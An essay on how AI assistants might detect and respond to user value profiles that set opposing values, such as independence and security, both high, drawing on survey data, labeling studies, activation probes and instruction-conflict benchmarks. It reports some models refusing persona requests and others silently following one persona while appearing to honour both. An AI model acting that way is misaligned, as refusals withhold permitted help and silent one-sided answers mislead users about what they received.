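With r at −0.2, d² is 10 for a profile of +2 and +2 on opposing values, and about 6.7 for a profile of +2 and −2. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the share of people at least that far from the average in any direction is e^(−d²/2), or 0.7 percent for the first profile and 3.6 percent for the second. Both profiles are rare mainly because each has two ratings far from the average, even though the second fits the circle perfectly.

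Rarity and incoherence can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | Fits the circle | Goes against the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Benevolence high, power low | Self-direction and security both somewhat above the person's own average |
| Rare | Power and achievement first, universalism last | Self-direction and security both far above everything else |

Someone who puts power and achievement first is unusual, because nearly everyone ranks power near the bottom. In the median cultural group, dominance (power over people) falls 1.40 points below respondents' own average on the six-point scale. But a profile of power +2, achievement +2 and universalism −2 has a C of −0.87, so a model should be able to follow it easily. A detector that looked for rare profiles would flag this person and miss the typical European respondent, who cares more than average about two values on opposite sides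 of the circle.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used distances between profiles to build a varied test set, repeatedly picking the survey profile farthest from all those already chosen. A rarity detector would tend to flag these profiles, even though every one came from a real person.

The 53,472 people are also a poor standard for what is normal. Most of the 49 groups were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit. The United States, Poland and German-speaking Switzerland accounted for 29 percent of the respondents, while Ghana accounted for 400 people. A profile that is common in Ghana could therefore look rare in the pooled data. Schwartz and Cieciuch warn that norms would be misleading, partly because the questionnaire didn't pass the statistical test for comparing average scores between groups.

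The published percentiles describe the 49 group averages, not individuals. Half of the groups average between 0.47 and 0.73 on self-direction in action. A user who scores 1.2 would be well outside that range but could still be quite ordinary, because individuals vary much more than group averages do. A developer would need the individual answers, preferably from people similar to the users.

Even with perfect data, a profile's rarity is better evidence of a mistake than of incoherence. Someone who drags a slider to +2 by accident will often produce a profile that few people hold, and a model might reasonably ask about it. But a rare profile can also be deliberate, as it is for the novelist who wants a rare character.

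### Checking whether the question involves both values

Neither profile check uses the question, so both would give the same result for a question about laptop insurance as for one about resigning. A third detector has a language model label the values in the question, using relevance scores like those of Poole and Jahanbakhsh, and flags the request only if both requested values are central to the question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a looser rule when they counted value tensions, one that counts even self-direction and universalism as a tension, although they are adjacent on the circle.

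A model can detect an incoherent value request only if it can label values reliably. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked for the three values that each text expressed most clearly. The twenty models that gave usable output put the correct value first 68.3 percent of the time and included it in their three choices 89.2 percent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, put it first 85.9 percent of the time.

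In about half of their errors (50.9 percent), the models chose a value next to the correct one, roughly twice as often as their general preferences for certain labels would produce. They chose the opposite value in only 6.4 percent. So the models usually found the right part of the circle, but they made some mistakes much more often than the reverse. They labeled 16.5 percent of the conformity texts as security, but only 1.9 percent of the security texts as conformity. They also mistook security for power about four times as often as expected. For example, a model might read a parent's strict rule about strangers as a wish for control.

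If a detector needs two correct labels, and the model recognizes each value 68.3 percent of the time with independent errors, it will get both right on only 47 percent of questions. Accepting any of the model's top three choices raises this to 80 percent but also produces more false alarms. These estimates are rough, because each of the texts had one main value, while a question about quitting a job has at least two. Ordinary questions may also be harder, since the researchers kept only texts on which two other models had agreed.

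People often disagree about these labels too. Two annotators chose the same value for 62.4 percent of the Russian texts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, found much less agreement when 1,079 Americans rated how strongly posts on X expressed each of the nineteen values. The table shows how well a person's ratings of a post matched those from other sources.

| A person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
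|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

The measure is harsh, because most values score zero on most posts and one small difference can rearrange the whole ranking. Still, some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the nineteen values, including self-direction in action and personal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. A user who cares strongly about security may see it at stake in a question that a model labels as being about money. The adjusted model partly corrected for such differences using each person's answers to 25 calibration questions.

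Labeling models look better when researchers compare them with a group's average judgment. On 4,503 of the same posts, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that their model was typically off by 1.45 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.74 for a single human annotator. Models also do better on clearer texts. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), graduate students accepted 83.5 percent of a model's value labels for 60 written moral dilemmas. But the students only had to accept or reject labels they were shown, which makes agreement easier than choosing labels independently.

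The choice of labeling model can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini labeled the values in morals that people had written for stories. GPT-4o found no Schwartz value in 35.9 percent of them, and Gemini found none in 4.8 percent. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to Gemini without adjusting the threshold could see many more alarms on the same questions. For morals written by language models, the figures were 2.6 and 0.1 percent. Values are evidently easier to spot in model-written text, so a detector tested on model-written scenarios may do worse on real users' questions.

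Even a correct label shows only that a question involves both values. The values may not conflict, because an option such as a year's leave may serve both. The detector would need to list the options, score each on both values, and report a conflict only if no option does well enough on both.

A developer could also skip the labels and ask a model directly whether a request contains constraints that "cannot be satisfied simultaneously", as *ConInstruct* (2025) does for ordinary instructions. Its test conflicts are explicit and unambiguous, such as two incompatible requirements for the same text. But whether self-direction and security can be satisfied together depends on facts about the user's savings and employer that the prompt may not include.

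### Reading the model's activations

A model's hidden states may show how it will handle a conflict before it writes anything. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tests this with ten values that a developer might want in an assistant, including honesty, helpfulness, privacy, autonomy and wellbeing. In one of the paper's requests, a user has decided to empty a retirement account early to buy a food truck and wants the withdrawal letter and a launch plan. The request sets the user's autonomy against their long-term wellbeing, which makes it similar to the business question.

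In most of the experiments, a system prompt tells the model which value to put first. After the model has answered, a judge model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer preserves each value, and the difference between the two scores is the outcome. For each pair of values, Che and Wu fit a linear formula that predicts this outcome from the hidden state. They then look for an axis that the formulas for different pairs have in common. In the simplest version, each hidden state has one position z on that axis and each value has one number λ, called its loading. The predicted outcome for values i and j is

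m = (λᵢ − λⱼ) z

With invented loadings of 0.4 for autonomy and −0.2 for wellbeing, a hidden state at z = 1.5 gives m = 0.9, which predicts that autonomy will prevail. At z = −1, m is −0.6, which predicts that wellbeing will prevail. Ten loadings give a prediction for all 45 pairs of values, including pairs with no labeled answers.

Che and Wu measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that an answer that violates the stated priority gets a higher risk score than one that respects it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. On pairs they had left out of the fitting, the method averaged 0.69 to 0.81 across five models when it read the hidden states of the full answer. It worked best on conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy and less well on those between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

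The early predictions matter more for a detector. Reading only the end of the prompt, before the model had written a word, the method reached 0.79 to 0.88 on three pairs of values, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a text classifier. Che and Wu got these results by using labeled answers for each pair instead of relying on the loadings alone. The text classifier was also a weak baseline, since it only counted words and word pairs and did no better than a rule based solely on which value the prompt put first. Comparing the method with a language model that reads the same prompt would be a harder test.

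When the prompt stated no priority, the early predictions still reached 0.73 to 0.79, while the text classifier performed close to chance. This is encouraging for requests like the one about the business, where the user hasn't said which value should come first.

But the method doesn't detect incoherent requests. Someone has to tell it which two values conflict, and it then predicts which will prevail. A confident prediction that autonomy will prevail doesn't show whether the user asked for something impossible.

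A prediction near zero doesn't show this either. The outcome is zero for an answer that scores 80 on both values and for one that scores 10 on both, although only the first is a good compromise. Che and Wu left such near ties out of their main evaluation, even though they matter most to a user who wants both values honored. In the three Qwen models, near ties made up about 19 percent of answers for the ten main pairs and more than half for the six pairs of protective values.

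A conflict detector would need to measure the two values separately. If both self-direction and security were strong in a hidden state, the question would probably involve both. Abootorabi and colleagues built vectors for twenty values that could be a starting point, but they designed and tested these vectors for steering a model, not for reading requests. Because the detector would do the same job as labeling the question, it would have to outperform a model that simply reads the question.

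### Placing values that users describe in their own words

Checking a request against the circle requires locating each value on it, and many users won't use Schwartz's terms. The user with the business plan might ask for advice that respects "choosing my own projects" and "never having to worry about rent". An embedding model could place such phrases on the circle. It turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists.

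*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embeddings reflect the human pattern. The researchers embedded the 57 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and correlated these embeddings instead of people's answers. The first results contained almost no negative correlations, a problem other researchers had found with personality questionnaires. Any two items share a lot of ordinary language, such as "It is important to him", so even items about opposing values have somewhat similar embeddings. Without negative correlations, a program can't tell an opposing value from an unrelated one.

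The solution was to subtract the average embedding of all 57 items from each item's embedding, which removes what the items have in common. This is the same operation as centering a person's ratings. Opposing values then correlated negatively. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations from the best embedding model correlated at 0.74 with the human ones, explaining 55 percent of the variation.

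The resulting map was roughly circular. After rotating it to match the human map, Pellert and colleagues found agreement of 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, and called this agreement fair. By the cutoffs that Schwartz and Cieciuch apply to cultural groups, 0.88 falls short of a match and 0.82 is a clear mismatch.

To place a user's phrase on the circle of values, a developer could embed it, subtract the questionnaire's average, and correlate the result with each value. The developer would then draw an arrow for each correlation, as long as the correlation is strong, pointing toward that value's position or directly away from it if the correlation is negative. The sum of the arrows gives the phrase's angle. Suppose the phrase about rent correlates at 0.5 with security (324°), 0.3 with power (0°) and −0.4 with self-direction (144°). Its angle is then about 333°, close to security and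 slightly toward power. This procedure extends Pellert and colleagues' method, and they didn't test it.

The average that the developer subtracts has to come from a broad set of values, such as the full questionnaire. If the program subtracts the average of only the two phrases in a request, with embeddings y₁ and y₂, the results are (y₁ − y₂)/2 and (y₂ − y₁)/2. These are exact opposites whatever the phrases mean, so "kindness" and "helping my friends" would appear to be in total conflict.

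Negation is another likely source of errors. Researchers reverse the ratings of negatively worded questionnaire items, but Pellert and colleagues say it isn't clear how to reverse an embedding. "I'm tired of always playing it safe" could land near security because it is about safety. Questionnaire items are also cleaner than most of what users write, since psychologists worded each one to express a single value.

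Developers could also use embeddings built specifically for values, as Kim and colleagues did, or a language model. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) has a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how important each of the ten values is to a piece of reasoning, and keeps the values rated 4 or 5. Ten psychologists checked 3,000 of these assignments. A language model can also handle the sentence about playing it safe, and a short list of phrases takes little extra computation. The simplest solution is to show the user the proposed value and let them correct it.

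### What false alarms cost

Even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if incoherent requests are rare. Suppose a detector separates incoherent requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.88, the best of Che and Wu's early results on a different task. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 percent of the incoherent requests will also flag about 20 percent of the harmless ones.

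The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate b, which is the share of requests that are really incoherent:

correct share = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

Nobody has measured b. As a stand-in, we can treat the 23 value tensions that Poole and Jahanbakhsh found among 10,000 opening messages to chatbots as the incoherent requests. This may overcount them, since the users may not have held both values. The developer could run the detector on every message or only on the 92 requests for personal advice, assuming a program can pick those out perfectly.

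| | All 10,000 messages | The 92 advice requests |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent requests | 23 | 23 |
| Caught | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 1,995 | 14 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 57% |

If the detector ran on all messages, it would raise more than a hundred false alarms for every correct one. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 20 percent to about 0.2 percent without missing more real cases. Finding the advice requests first and running the detector only on those increases the share of correct alarms more than any plausible improvement to the detector.

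Whether an alarm is worth raising also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a conflict does ten times as much harm as a needless alarm, alarms are worthwhile when more than 1 in 11 (about 9 percent) are correct. The detector's alarms are correct far more often than that when it runs only on advice requests, but far less often when it runs on all messages.

These averages don't show which users get the false alarms. A check of the profile alone gives the same result every time, so a user who keeps self-direction and security at +2 would trigger it with every message. If that user sends 200 messages a year and two of them involve a real choice between the values, 198 of the alarms will be false. If the question check also had to flag a message before an alarm was raised, about 40 false alarms would remain, because that check has a false alarm rate of 20 percent. That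 is still many more than most users would ever see, though this user did nothing unusual except set two sliders high.

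## Refusing, blending or flagging the request

A model that finds a conflict between two values can decline the request, give one answer that tries to serve both, or tell the user that the values conflict. If the model is wrong about the conflict, declining does more harm than adding a sentence to its answer, because the user loses the help they came for rather than a few seconds of reading.

To compare these responses on the business question, suppose the user has ten months of living expenses saved and the business costs little to start. The user still asks for self-direction and security at +2 each.

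### When refusing fits

A model that refused might answer:

> I can't give you advice that puts both independence and security first, because the two conflict. Could you lower the priority of one and ask again?

This is a poor answer because it treats the request as impossible. The request is unusual but not contradictory, and a year's leave might serve both values fairly well.

Refusing makes more sense when no answer could do what the request literally asks. A single message might set security at both +2 and −2. The model can't follow that, but it can ask which number the user meant, so it has little reason to stop at a refusal. A user might also ask for a guarantee, such as a plan that makes them independent and is certain to protect their income. The model should then decline the guarantee and help with the rest:

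> I can't promise that your income is safe, because a new business may earn nothing for months. I can help you work out how long your savings would last and when to go back to paid work.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states that "If an instruction cannot be fulfilled, the assistant should be explicit about this". The model should then try to follow the remaining instructions, and refuse outright only if it has no way to proceed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

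Most of the refusals that researchers have measured were caused by the content of a single value rather than by a conflict between values. Kim and colleagues ran a refusal detector on the answers of the ten models they had steered. Refusals peaked at a target of −2 and were fairly rare for positive targets. Claude 4 Sonnet and gpt-oss-20b refused comparatively often, while Grok-4 was among the models that refused least. The models differed most on universalism and benevolence, where Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal rate was more than 20 percent higher than other models'. For Claude at least, the main trigger seems to have been a request to play someone who doesn't care about other people.

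A request for self-direction and security at +2 each has no negative target, so it is unlikely to trigger this kind of refusal. Conflict alone seldom leads to a refusal either. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested models with two opposing personas in one system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The personas had equal standing, and the prompt gave no rule for settling conflicts between them. One of the eight pairs was a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider, which is close to the business question. Across all eight pairs, the five small to mid-sized models declined, deflected or asked the user which persona to follow in only 2 percent of their answers to ordinary tasks.

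An open refusal has the advantage of letting the user know that the model didn't do what they asked. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 Sonnet openly declined to play someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them. Given the same prompt, Phi-4 suggested dividing the money between a charity and a luxury. This compromise looks sensible, but it ignores the requested value, and the user would have no sign of that from the reply.

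How often models refuse also depends on how the developer describes the person. When Kim and colleagues replaced the named value with a few statements that the person had supposedly made or agreed with, most of the models refused less. In its published reply to this version, Claude declined to guess the person's character, but it listed some things to consider and asked what mattered most to them, which is closer to flagging the request than to refusing it.

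If the profile alone triggers refusals, the model will refuse to discuss laptop insurance as well as the user's business plan. This rule is meant to keep profiles coherent, but the user can get around it by setting security to 0. The profile then becomes less accurate because it no longer records that they care about security, and later advice about a mortgage will leave security out.

### Four ways to blend

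Blending can take several forms, which lead to different advice.

| Form | Sample answer to the business question |
|---|---|
| Weighted compromise | "Ask for a year's leave and start the business on a small scale." |
| Ranking with a tie-break | "Both values matter equally to you, so take the step you can undo. Keep the job for now and look at this again in six months." |
| Divided decision | "Put six months of living expenses where the business can't touch them. Then resign, set your own hours, and give it four months." |
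| Two answers side by side | "If independence should decide this, resign. If security should, keep the job and drop the idea." |

A compromise needs an option that satisfies each value to a fair degree. If the employer won't grant leave, the model may have no such option to recommend.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh rank values by the user's score for each value and its relevance to the question. This user's two values tie, so a developer would have to add a tie-break. Choosing the step that is easier to undo would tend to favor security whenever someone asks about leaving a job, selling a house or moving abroad, since people can usually resign later more easily than they can get an old job back. The user's next-highest value is a better tie-break because it at least comes from the user. Someone who also cares about achievement might lean toward the business, and someone who cares about conformity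 might stay.

The model can also divide the decision and apply each value to a different part. The plan sets aside six months of savings for security and leaves the working hours and the other four months of savings to self-direction. This follows Schwartz's remark that people pursue competing values through different acts, and it can work better than a compromise because the user can follow each value fully within its part. It fails when both values require the same thing. If the business would take eight months to earn anything, the user would have to live on some of the savings set aside for security.

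Giving two answers side by side lets the user choose. That works in a conversation, but an AI agent can't both send a resignation letter and not send it.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the most common result was an answer that followed one persona and dropped the other, at 45 percent. Another 30 percent of the answers were compromises, and 23 percent presented the two personas separately. A judge model rated each answer on a scale from −2 to +2 between the two personas, and 35 percent of the compromises leaned to one side of the midpoint. For the risk-taker and risk-avoider pair, 22 percent leaned toward taking risks and 3 percent toward avoiding them. A second judge rated 54 percent of the answers it called compromises as off the midpoint, so the share that lean to one side is uncertain.

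The prompt's wording affected the form of the models' answers. The models gave more separate answers when the prompt introduced each persona in its own sentence, and more one-sided answers when it ran the two descriptions together without naming either persona. For the two risk personas, on average, about half of the answers would have to change form for the results of one wording to match those of another. Rephrasing a prompt without changing its structure changed the form of only about 3 percent of answers across the eight pairs.

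The order of the personas mattered for this pair as well. Answers averaged 0.55 points toward risk when the risk-taker came first and 0.09 points toward caution when the risk-avoider came first. Order made little difference over all eight pairs, but a user who lists self-direction before security may still get bolder advice. A developer who wants a particular form of blending should ask for it explicitly.

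### When a compromise beats two separate answers

Suppose a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 on self-direction and on security. Advice to resign scores (10, 0), and advice to stay scores (0, 10). A model that alternates between the two across similar questions averages (5, 5). On both values, a compromise that scores (6, 6) is better than that average, and one that scores (4, 4) is worse.

The same comparison works for uneven scores. If the two single-value answers score (A, 0) and (0, B), giving the first one a fraction p of the time averages (pA, (1 − p)B). A compromise that scores (a, b) beats some such mixture on both values exactly when

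a/A + b/B > 1

The sum is 1.2 for (6, 6) and 0.8 for (4, 4). A lopsided compromise at (8, 3) also passes, with 1.1. Doubling every security score would double both b and B and leave the sum unchanged, so the test works even for measures like Kim and colleagues', which have no common scale across values. However, the test requires that the answer that ignores a value score 0 on that value's scale.

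The best scores an answer can reach form a curve, often called a frontier. The curve bulges outward, past (5, 5), when a question has good intermediate options, such as a year's leave or a four-day week. It sags inward when half measures fail. For example, someone who runs a business at night and arrives at work exhausted may end up with a failing business and a warning from their employer.

Averages matter less for a decision that the user makes only once. If a model picks one of the two extreme answers at random, the user gets either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never the average of (5, 5). A user who doesn't want either value badly neglected may prefer a guaranteed (4, 4). For example, if their satisfaction with scores (a, b) is √a + √b, it is 4 for the compromise and about 3.2 for either extreme. By this measure, any even compromise above (2.5, 2.5) is better than the random choice.

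Showing both answers lets the user choose, which avoids a gamble. It is the best option for people who discover which value matters more to them only when they see what each would mean in practice, because they can then take the answer that scores 10 on that value. Someone who is still torn after reading both gets little from them and would be better off with a compromise, even a fairly weak one.

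The experiments on combined values don't show where this frontier lies. Kim and colleagues plot how far each pair of requested intensities moves a model on both values, such as conformity and hedonism. But each point is an average over many questions, so a model that favors conformity on half of them and hedonism on the rest lands on the same point as one that balances the two every time. On Lee and colleagues' scale, an answer that serves both personas well and one that serves both badly can each score 0. To find the frontier, researchers would have to score every answer on both values separately and compare it with single-value answers to the same question.

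### How readers receive a mixed argument

A compromise also has to convince the user. Speakers who appeal to two values at once often present one as a means to the other, as in "keeping your job will make you freer." Maio, Hahn and colleagues tested how well such arguments work when the values are similar and when they are opposed (*Social values as arguments*, 2014). They reasoned that combining different values might appeal to a wider range of interests, but might also make the link between them harder to believe.

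In the first experiment, 60 psychology students at a British university read short texts that recommended one value because it promotes another. One text had three versions, which recommended creativity because it increases curiosity, social influence or a sense of social order. Creativity is a self-direction value and social order is a security value, so the last version paired the same two values as the business question. Each student read three texts on different topics, one for each kind of pairing, and rated how persuasive each was from 1 to 10.

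| How the two values relate | Average persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Similar | 6.48 |
| At right angles on the value circle | 6.02 |
| Opposing | 5.75 |

Similar values were significantly more persuasive than opposing or unrelated ones. The difference between opposing and unrelated values wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that opposing values are less persuasive than unrelated ones.

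The second experiment used random pairings, such as "Obedience promotes Success." Fifty students each rated 20 of these statements, and they agreed less as the two values got farther apart on Schwartz's map. The fitted difference between the closest and the most distant pairs was about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how plausible the students found each statement. Distance mattered more to students who enjoy thinking hard. Among 100 students in India, it mattered only to those who enjoy thinking hard, and the effect was much smaller.

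The last experiment used two slightly altered versions of a real party's policy statement. One argued that broadmindedness would make society fairer, and the other argued that the pursuit of wealth would. The 82 British students rated the broadmindedness version 5.99 for persuasiveness and the wealth version 5.13, again on a ten-point scale. Plausibility again accounted for the difference.

All of these texts claimed that one value leads to the other, and none explained how. A model can instead describe the year's leave as a plan that gives up some independence to protect the rent, which doesn't require the user to believe that security produces independence. If it does claim that savings will make the user freer, it should give the reason, for example that someone with ten months of expenses in the bank can turn down bad clients. The students also hadn't asked for advice that honors both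 values. A user who has may be easier to convince, but Maio and colleagues didn't test whether caring about the values changes the effect.

### A note, a question or a report

A model that flagged the conflict might answer:

> Independence and security conflict here, so no plan will give you both in full. I'd ask for a year's leave and start small. If your employer says no, the decision depends on whether you could live with ten months of savings and no salary.

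When a model flags the request, it adds a note about the conflict to its answer. The note takes a few seconds to read, and the user still gets a recommendation. The model describes the conflict as part of the decision. Calling the user's values inconsistent would be wrong about many people, since it is fairly ordinary to care a great deal about both.

A model can instead ask a question before it answers. "Does your employer offer unpaid leave?" is a good question because the reply could change the advice. "Which matters more to you?" is a poor one for somebody who has just said that both matter equally. Often the model can skip the question and say what to do in each case, as the last sentence of the sample answer does. Asking first is worth the delay when there are too many cases to cover or when the model is about to do something hard to reverse, such as sending the resignation letter.

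Sometimes the user didn't choose the values. A careers service might offer an assistant whose developer has set both self-direction and security to +2. Users who have never seen those settings can't change them, and a note about them would only be confusing. OpenAI says in its 2025 Spec that users may not know about a developer's messages to the model. It also describes applications in which a program needs the model's output in a precise format, and an unexpected question could break such a program.

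In these cases, the model can tell the user about the trade-off in their own decision and report the conflict in the settings to the developer. These reports also help the developer notice and rewrite a profile that causes trouble in hundreds of conversations, a pattern that users can't see because each gets only one odd answer.

### How often models report a conflict

Models report conflicts much less often than they can detect them. *ConInstruct* starts from 100 requests for emails, plans, stories and similar texts, each with several constraints. It then adds constraints that contradict the existing ones, so that an email might have to contain both exactly five sentences and at least ten. It first tests whether models can tell that a request contains a conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3 percent and GPT-4o 84.9 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false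 alarms.

The results were very different when the models simply received the requests. With one or two conflicts in a request, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them 97.5 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best but mentioned a conflict in only 45 percent of cases. It asked the user for clarification in 36 percent, and in 9 percent it resolved the conflict itself and told the user. Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 32 percent with one or two conflicts to 64 percent with five or six.

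The researchers then added an instruction to look for conflicts and ask about them. The table shows how often four models asked the user to clarify.

| Model | Request with a conflict, no added instruction | Request with a conflict, added instruction | Request without a conflict, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
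| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The instruction worked, but it also led the models to produce questions about conflicts that weren't there, which none of them had done before. If real conflicts are rare, most of the models' questions will be needless. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing requests that contain a real conflict from those that don't.

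*ConInstruct* treats asking for clarification as the best response to conflicting instructions because it leaves the user in control. This makes sense for sentence counts, since an email can't have both five sentences and ten. The argument is less convincing for opposing values, because one plan may serve both, and the model can also leave the user in control by answering and noting the conflict.

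Lee and colleagues found a similar gap with personas, which are closer to value profiles than sentence counts are. When they asked models whether the two assigned personas were compatible, 96 percent of the replies mentioned a conflict. They also gave the models ordinary tasks that could expose the conflict, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income on horse races. Half of those answers mentioned no tension, 43 percent mentioned one, and 7 percent stated that the model couldn't fully satisfy both personas.

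The prompts may have contributed to this silence, because they told the models to answer in the first person as the assigned character, and a person deciding whether to bet has no reason to comment on a prompt. An assistant that gives advice in its own voice might mention the conflict more often. The answers that followed one persona without mentioning the other still show a risk for value profiles, because a user could easily mistake such an answer for advice that honored both values.

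### What OpenAI's published rules cover

OpenAI's 2025 Spec ranks instructions by source. The company's rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. If two messages from the same source conflict, the model should follow the later one. These rules settle many contradictions about a single value. If a user first sets security at +2 and later sets it at −2, the model should use −2. If the developer has fixed security at +2, the model should keep it there even if the user asks for −2.

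The ranking doesn't help when self-direction and security are both set to +2, because both settings come from the same user in the same message. Two other rules are more relevant. The model should disregard an instruction that it suspects is a mistake, which might cover a slider set to +2 by accident, and it should ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Neither rule covers what to recommend to a user who intends both settings and has already explained the situation.

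OpenAI has since updated the Spec, in August and October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October update, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. A tie between two requested values is one such situation.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the October changes. A new subsection, "consider context carefully," covers how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what people want. For the business question, this favors checking what the user has already said about savings and family before asking anything. The Spec also lists human agency among its five values and describes it as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves." When the user's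 opposing values are evenly balanced, that supports laying out the options and letting the user decide, rather than following the model's own leaning.

The older rules probably remain a good guide to the October edition, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a user who gives equal weight to two opposing values on a question that forces a choice between them.

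### Which response each view recommends

The three views on combining values call for different responses, and how they differ depends on what "opposing" means. They come closest to agreeing when a request contradicts itself, since none of them offers a way to follow both instructions. They disagree most about a profile that is merely unusual. Only someone who wants models to follow the human pattern has a reason to comment on such a profile before a question brings its values into conflict. When no option serves both values well, the views differ on how the model should choose. The table's recommendations are inferences from the arguments for each view.

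| What "opposing" means | Follow the human pattern | Carry out any combination | Settle it question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request sets security at both +2 and −2 | Flag: suggest the number that fits the user's other values, and ask for confirmation | Flag: follow the later message if there is one, and otherwise ask. Refuse only if the user insists on both | Flag: ask which number applies, but only when a question involves security |
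| Few people put both self-direction and security first | Flag: ask whether the user meant it, or lower the values and say so | Answer as requested, without comment | Answer as requested, without comment |
| No available option serves both values well | Blend: use the adjusted profile, and let the user's other values break a tie | Blend: give both values equal weight, with a note that the answer falls short of the request | Blend if a compromise or a divided plan works. Otherwise flag the conflict and set out both options for the user to choose |
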